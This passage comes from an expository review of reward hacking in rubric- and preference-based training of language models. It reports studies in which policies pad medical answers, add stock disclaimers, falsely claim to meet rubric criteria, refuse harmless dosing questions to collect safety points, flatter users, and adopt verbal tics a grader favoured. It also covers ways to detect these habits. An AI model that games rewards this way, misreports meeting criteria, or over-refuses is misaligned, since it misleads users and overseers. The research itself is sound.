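where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight. Pitfalls are worded so that avoiding the fault earns the weight. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one rating from 1 to 10.

Suppose a rubric has two wanted items, worth 5 and 3 points, and one unwanted item with a weight of −2. Avoiding the unwanted item earns 2 points, so the maximum is 10. A reply that contains all three items scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8, while a reply that contains only the 5-point item scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The policy therefore scores higher by adding the 3-point item, even if the unwanted item comes with it.

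A reply can also miss an essential criterion and still score well. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Two of the rubric's seven criteria are essential: using the right formula and recommending a safe dose. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A reply that met every criterion except the safe dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

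Even so, rubrics worked better than asking a grader for an overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When trained on rubrics with implicit aggregation, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when trained on direct ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%.

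A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. A model trained on direct ratings scored 23.9% on HealthBench. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it instead used a rubric written without one. Rubrics written from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from the physicians' own rubrics. A reference or a rubric alone therefore added about eight points, and a rubric written from a reference added about twelve.

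GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main tests, so some of the measured gain may come from its grading errors. Removing all the pitfall criteria from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model writing a rubric does not foresee the mistakes a policy will make.

### Measuring false credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how much of the reward comes from grader errors. Three of the team also co-wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI, in another, and kept all other training settings the same.

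Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as independent judges and applied the same rubrics to the same replies. On replies from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the judges' majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and most of its errors were false positives. The stronger grader agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

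Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three judges reject:

E = Σ w N J / Σ w N.

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts. N is 1 if the grader newly accepts the criterion, J is 1 if all three judges reject it, and w is its weight. If the grader newly accepts criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and all three judges reject only the 5-point one, the rate is 50%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count, which makes the measure conservative.

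| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end, most of the policy's apparent improvement under the weak grader was false credit. Larger policies did no better. In medicine, the false-credit rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In Yao and colleagues' refusal experiments, by contrast, larger models hacked the reward less.

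The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse, because it also rises when real improvements become rarer. The judges' scores measure quality as the rubric defines it. In the medical run with the weak grader, their average rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. By this measure, the grader's errors mostly wasted the second half of training.

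The results were similar on HealthBench, where a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. This suggests that rubric training with GPT-4o-mini produces some real improvement on HealthBench, at least if it stops early enough.

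### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit but all three judges denied it. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. A rubric for the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin could produce all three types.

- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires the bleeding risk and two warning signs. The reply gives only the risk, and the grader accepts it.
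- **Something left unsaid (34.6%).** The criterion requires an explanation of why the combination is dangerous. The reply only advises against it, and the grader fills in the reason.
- **A loose match (29.4%).** The criterion requires the statement that ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining. The reply says that it may upset the stomach, and the grader treats the two as equivalent.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. That makes the errors fairly predictable, though the classification depends on language models.

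A policy can also earn credit by falsely claiming to have met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly made such claims when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight replies received full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished better replies from worse ones on those prompts.

### Knowing when to stop

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view.

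1. The policy receives each of 300 prompts along with its rubric and writes ten replies.
2. The policy calculates the average log-probability per token of each reply with the rubric still visible, ℓ_rubric.
3. It does the same with only the prompt visible, ℓ_prompt.
4. The gap is the average difference,

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric).

If a reply scores −1.2 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the difference, Δ, is −0.5. As Δ approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

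In all four main runs, Δ rose and fell with the judges' score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, Δ peaked partway through training, close to when the judges' score peaked. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of the judges' reward. Stopping at the peak of the training reward, which came near the end, lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

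This works because the policy writes well when it is given the rubric. The untrained model scored 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric, about twice what any trained policy in that run scored without it. If a model responded to a criterion about warmth by gushing, the gap would close as it learned to gush without the rubric. Δ also can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover, because its target is the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric.

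### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had three models judge replies from before and after training, with and without a rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's reply on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

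| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judges rated the replies as more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The overall rating fell less with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by about one point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained policy's reply in only 37.6% of comparisons.

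How bad this is depends partly on the judges' instructions. The judges had no prompt-specific rubric, but they had to rate conciseness among other qualities and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors in each reply, with three or four errors earning a 3. So a reply nearly three times as long could lose points for accuracy even if each statement was just as reliable as before.

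This seems to be roughly what happened. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt at different stages of training. Replies that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to make more factual claims and more incorrect ones, but meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The policy was padding its answers with extra claims, which were false at about the usual rate. This is still harmful to a patient reading the answer, but it is different from becoming careless with facts.

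The effect was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The difference in prompts is a more likely explanation than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the judges giving these ratings did not see them.

The judges are language models and may share blind spots with the graders. On about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science decisions, the judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. But that test covered only whether a reply met a criterion, and no people checked the overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between runs could be chance.

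### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly reward replies for including things. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was for something the reply should contain, and only 8.6% was for being free of errors or avoiding a particular fault. The strong-grader run improved almost entirely on criteria that rewarded content.

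| What earns the points | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Listing several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A disclaimer or safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
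| Containing no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The total rubric score rose by 13.5 points. About 13.4 of those points came from criteria rewarding content, calculated by multiplying each change by its weight. Disclaimers and safety advice made up 8.4% of the weight but contributed about 2.9 points, over a fifth of the gain. They are easy to add, since "consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical answer.

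Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many faults at once, but a reply loses those points with its first error, so further false claims carry no extra penalty. The base model's replies already failed such criteria 64% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations. They did not retrain the policy with more criteria that penalize faults, which would have tested the explanation directly.

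### Missing criteria or adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the kind of controlled comparison that was missing. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the share of available points a reply earns on the detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. The scores here are averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

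| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, with one criterion for staying on topic | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups, where each group must be met in full | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
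| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking help.

The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets points for easy criteria make up for missing the decision that matters. This is supported by a test on the untrained model's answers, in which naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect.

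Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, so how the criteria's points are combined matters. But adding one criterion for staying on topic recovered 8.2 points, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave things out. Some of that gain may come from the new criterion's close resemblance to the physicians' own. Neither change restored the original level, and combining rewritten groups with the extra criterion reached only 43.1.

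These results point to a drawback of addressing grader errors by splitting a compound criterion into separate parts. In a weighted sum, each part then earns points by itself, so the policy can collect points for the easy parts and skip the hard one. Splitting should still make the criterion easier to grade and remove the most common type of false credit.

Length was more a symptom than a cause of poor appropriateness, since halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the base model helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Imitation training did much better. A model trained to imitate replies that had scored well on rubrics reached an appropriateness score of 66.3 and matched the best rubric-trained policies on HealthBench, but it lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam.

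Rubric rewards do not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 29 reusable medical criteria, applying only those relevant to each prompt and subtracting a point for each fault found. The policy's answers did not get longer, and in some settings they got shorter. The penalties alone may not explain this, because the tasks involved interpreting health data and writing clinical documents, which may favor brevity. Yang and colleagues warn that short answers can still contain stock phrasing and too many disclaimers.

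The damage also varied by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rated answers across subjects on the same four criteria: focus, fit to the user, repetition and honesty about uncertainty. Training with a weighted sum lowered the average score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Much of the loss in science and dialogue came from repetition and unnecessary material.

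Two judges without rubrics favored opposite models on science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's reply in about 99% of the comparisons where it had a consistent preference, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra detail to be worth the length. A judge without a rubric still applies its own standards for a good answer, so the 78.4% preference that Mahmoud and colleagues measured could have been quite different with other judges or instructions.

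### Boilerplate in refusals

Developers already use rubrics to train refusal. *RUBAS* (2026) applies them to the safety of AI agents that use software tools. It compares them with a simpler rule that rewards a reply to a harmful request only if the model refuses and uses no tools. A rubric can also check whether the model explains its refusal and offers a safe alternative, but these criteria reward the presence of an element, and a model can learn to satisfy them with stock phrases.

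*AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for revising rubrics during training, gives a medical example. The policy often refused harmless questions about missed doses and minor side effects. It probably still earned points on three safety-related criteria, because it avoided any change to the dose, recommended a consultation and used cautious language.

An invented rubric shows how this could happen. Suppose a user has missed a blood pressure pill, and the criteria are correct guidance (4 points), signs that call for medical help (2), no unsafe change to the dose (2) and advice to ask a pharmacist (2). A good answer scores 1.0. "I can't advise on medication, so please ask your pharmacist" scores 0.4. A poor attempt that suggests a double dose but mentions the pharmacist scores 0.2. If the policy rarely produces the good answer, refusal will score highest among its usual replies, and GRPO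 will reinforce it.

Penalizing all refusals had earlier made the policy behave worse on high-risk questions about doses. The revised rubric reduced the points for generic safety language and rewarded standard guidance. It penalized refusals only when the request was clearly harmless and the reply offered neither next steps nor a reason. This diagnosis came from a language model reading training outputs, so it is more a plausible account than a measurement.

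Disclaimers and safety language may do little to make replies safer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the share of disclaimer and safety criteria that replies met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' rating for safety fell slightly. Mu and colleagues partly protected their Rule Based Rewards against this by fitting the weights so that an ideal reply outranked flawed ones. A developer who used a separate rubric for each prompt would have to check that ranking thousands of times.

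### Honesty and tone

The main danger for honesty is that a model can earn points by adding claims that match a criterion, and often loses none if those claims are false. A criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" also rewards a stock hedge, even when the model has good reason to be sure of its answer, unless the grader can check whether the doubt was justified.

The results for tone are more encouraging. Writing was the only area where appropriateness improved, and both judges without rubrics preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. They also preferred its dialogue, though one did so only narrowly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why writing improved. The reason may partly be that its writing rubrics gave almost no credit for naming an item without developing it.

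That makes style a reasonable use for rubrics, but good writing is only part of tone. Many complaints about an assistant's tone are about things it should leave out, such as flattery, lecturing or repeated apologies. A rubric that only rewards empathy doesn't discourage these faults. Adding criteria against them would help only if the policy gained more points by avoiding them than it could by adding more warmth.

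## Tone: hidden grader preferences and verbal tics

A program can count exclamation marks, but it can't tell whether a joke is appropriate for someone whose father has just died. So developers have people or language models score tone. A grader may compare replies with a written description of the desired style, a reward model may predict which reply people would choose, or users may click a thumbs-up button. Scores from both people and models reflect preferences that aren't in the written criteria, and training can turn a slight preference into a pattern in most replies.

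### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mathematically analyze sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They start from the known result that ideal training with a penalty for drifting from the base model reweights that model's replies by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

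Suppose a grader scores every flattering reply δ points higher than an otherwise equal plain one. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(δ/β). If the base model flatters in 10% of its replies and δ is 0.1, flattery rises to 45% of replies with β at 0.05 and to 94% with β at 0.02. Someone checking a few scores by hand could easily overlook a difference of 0.1.

Real scores vary from reply to reply, so the general condition uses averages. Agreement with a mistaken user becomes more common exactly when e^(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. Under light training, the kind of reply with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common, even if agreeing replies usually score worse.

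Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of samples made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

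They also derive the smallest penalty that would stop the growth. On prompts where the user is wrong, the trainer subtracts

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

from agreeing replies whenever this number is positive. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting replies. They did not train a model with this penalty. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

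### Planting a preference in the grader

In an ordinary training run, nobody has a full list of the grader's tastes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one taste at a time. In their setup, called CHERRL, one grader scores each reply against a rubric. A second grader checks only for the planted feature. The reward is

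r = r_clean + 0.5 · b,

where r_clean is the first grader's score and b is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the two scores stay separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts collecting the bonus instead of improving.

Suppose four replies have clean scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the last one praises itself. The self-praise raises its reward to 0.9, which makes the group average 0.675. The worst reply then gets an advantage of +0.225 and the three better ones get −0.075 each, before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

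Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. They did one run per dataset for each of four planted features, eight runs in all, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both graders. The features were certain words, a fixed three-part layout, blessing phrases and self-praise. The favored words were related to "empower" in one dataset and formed a "feel free" closing in the other. Self-praise was usually a closing note about how well the answer met the request.

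Hacking appeared in six of the eight, with the total reward climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures passed set thresholds: the average gap between total and clean reward, and the share of top-scoring replies with the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common starting step. The ranges below run from the earliest starting step to the latest. The last column is the trained model's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on IFBench.

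| Planted preference | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

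The policy never exploited blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in the time available. This fits how GRPO works, since a bonus that no reply in a group receives can't affect the update. The policy might still have found them in a longer run.

### Why the policy found some preferences sooner

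The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to appear in good replies. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the ratio is

(odds that a good reply has the feature) / (odds that a poor reply has it).

Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted a reply as good if its clean score was above 0.5. If 20% of good replies and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, so the ratio is 0.53.

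Their explanation is that a feature found mostly in good replies becomes more common as the policy learns the task, which gives the bonus more to reinforce. Self-praise was more common in poor replies, so learning the task would have held it back. Within each dataset, hacking always began later when the ratio was lower, which fits this explanation.

The account is less convincing across datasets. The favored words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio, yet hacking began sooner for two other preferences. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that a lower ratio still went with a later start, but their figures don't support this. With both bonuses, the VerInstruct layout had a higher ratio than the HealthBench words (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), but hacking began much later (step 316 against 133, and step 262 against 70). How often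 the policy initially produces a feature could matter as much as whether the feature accompanies good answers.

A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. For the HealthBench words, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Once hacking had begun, most of the planted features spread quickly. The favored words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of replies in 18 to 29 steps, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each feature is to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each one, it produced the words 100% of the time, blessing phrases 98.7%, self-praise 95% and the layout 66%. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single case because only the layout was hard to produce.

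### What the bonus cost

Training with only the clean grader raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a planted preference for blessing phrases or certain words, the model kept a small part of that gain. With a planted preference for self-praise, its score fell to 36.1. On IFBench, clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while each of the three planted preferences left the model below its starting score.

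On both datasets, self-praise did the most damage but was the last preference to take hold, so a run that ended at step 400 would have looked safe.

Evaluation by a second language model may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to general requests, the VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned habits sometimes match the judging model's preferences.

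Graders can have hidden preferences that nobody planted. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training a dialogue model against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model became excessively polite, kept reaffirming what the other person had said, and asked needless questions. Better filtering of the dialogue prevented some of the simpler tricks, but adding a length-based reward led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in training.

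CHERRL's bonus is also larger and simpler than most natural biases, since it adds half a point whenever one feature is present. The experiments show how a policy finds and exploits a known preference, but they can't show how often ordinary graders have preferences strong enough to matter.

### Dating the change from training logs

A developer who suspects a hidden grader preference usually has only the training logs, with no clean score for comparison. Wang and colleagues built an agent to search such logs. The agent is given each step's prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus as a separate figure.

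The agent compares replies from early and late in training and proposes a pattern that might have spread. It then writes code to count the pattern at different steps, and narrows the search to the period when the pattern became common. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total. The layout run accounted for 82 of those steps, but the change in that run was gradual and the estimate still fell inside the reference range. In the other five runs, each estimate was off by 4 to 16 steps.

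Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six cases when given the same logs. Its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on which model it used. A simpler monitor, which read three replies at each of 16 fixed steps, missed all three HealthBench runs. Showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing that looks harmless in a single reply becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most replies.

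The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what had changed. In the HealthBench run with favored words, it cited the "feel free" closings as evidence but labeled the problem as growing length. It labeled the blessing phrases as padding with commentary. A developer who acted on those labels might have penalized long replies and left the grader's hidden preference in place.

The search costs about five cents a run. But every log in the main test contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted preference, and most of these preferences were easy to count once someone thought to look for them.

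### OpenAI's goblins

A similar preference showed up in the public version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more. OpenAI noticed the words, which mostly appeared in metaphors, while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and did not consider them alarming.

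Goblin mentions became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, but they were one way of sounding playful, and they raised the score consistently enough for the policy to learn them.

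The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. Habits can also spread through training data, because OpenAI reuses some model outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

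OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but incomplete. The word counts, the reward audit and the training data all support this explanation, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have shown how much of the habit came from it. OpenAI also does not say what kind of grader produced the reward, or how many extra points an answer got for mentioning goblins. The case therefore can't show whether a rubric, a reward model or some other grader is most likely to produce such a tic. In a controlled experiment with imitation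 training, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that goblin mentions taught under one set of instructions spread further when those instructions were close to the model's default persona.

### User approval and GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because of a more serious change in tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, completed on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

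The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so the new reward probably contributed to the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report testing each change separately.

A reward for playfulness accidentally produced the goblins. GPT-4o's reward, by contrast, measured whether users liked the reply, as intended. Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more accurately would not have helped, because some users like being told they are right.

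OpenAI's automated tests before launch raised no concerns, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by the same thumbs-up clicks it had used as a reward, so the trial wasn't an independent test. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let problems with personality or honesty block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

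### Empathy scored by simulated users

Some attempts to train tone have produced large gains. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort people, using a language model to play the user. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and explains the change. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

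The researchers call this reward verifiable because each change follows from stated reasoning about the user's situation, but the reward is still a language model's estimate of how someone would feel.

On a benchmark of emotional conversations, the best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. Scores in mathematics and instruction following fell by less than two points, and coding improved slightly. The model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Versions that didn't tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

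DeepSeek-V3 played the users both in training and in the benchmark, so the 66-point gain partly measures how well the policy learned to get high scores from that simulator. The score on everyday chat, which the training had not covered, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but the same simulator did the scoring there too. Praise also became much more frequent during training. The researchers present this as a sign of growing empathy, but a policy that had only learned to flatter would show the same increase.

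An outside audit supports part of the result. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the released models with simulated users who manipulated them, escalated conflicts or demanded unconditional validation. The best trained model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. The trained model was also better at detecting hidden intentions. It had learned to improve users' scores, but it was not measurably better at tracking their emotional state. These users were also simulated, and the audit used no human judges.

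Empathy rewards are also vulnerable to reward hacking. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a reward based only on the outcome soon plateaued, and results on held-out data then got worse. The policy had begun to exploit surface features of style. Multiplying the outcome reward by a term for the process suppressed this exploitation.

### When some users want validation

In RLVER's empathy training set, 24.6% of the simulated users privately hope to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the policy isn't told which ones. To test their effect, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the share of such users set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%.

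They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language models from different families recorded whether each reply cleared the poster of blame. Two human annotators labeled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, the model judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

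Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised the rate at which the policy cleared at-fault posters by 3 to 4 points. With no such users, the rate stayed at the base model's level of about 34%. The effect therefore came from the mix of users rather than from empathy training itself, and the mix in RLVER's own training set was enough to produce it.

The policy could have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it could have kept that ability and become more lenient. Signal-detection theory separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of blameless posters the model clears and F the share of at-fault posters it clears, and let z convert each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

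d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A lower d′ means the model is worse at distinguishing blameless posters from at-fault ones, and a lower c means it clears everyone more readily. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, while d′ did not fall. The base model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones. If d′ stayed the same, a drop of 0.46 in c would raise those figures to about 77% and 52%.

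Asking the model to say directly if the poster was wrong barely reduced the extra endorsement. With the request, at-fault posters still received about 11 points more endorsement than from the base model, compared with about 13 points without it. The policy couldn't identify the users who wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies that were given each user's goal. These endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and were stricter with other users. This protects people who want candor but not those who are wrong and want reassurance.

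The change barely showed on standard tests. The Qwen models' scores on a common sycophancy benchmark moved by about four points or less, and scores on an emotional intelligence benchmark showed no pattern. Five of six usable empathy models released by other groups also cleared at-fault posters more often than their base models did when the posters asked for honesty. The increase for RLVER's GRPO model was only 3 to 6 points. These models differ from their base models in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

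Rating the whole conversation instead of using the emotion score, with a rubric that did not mention agreement, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The rater could still see how pleased the user was. Penalizing endorsement gave inconsistent results across runs. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest auditing the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged, but they have not shown that this works. They trained only with simulated users, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

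### Training a character

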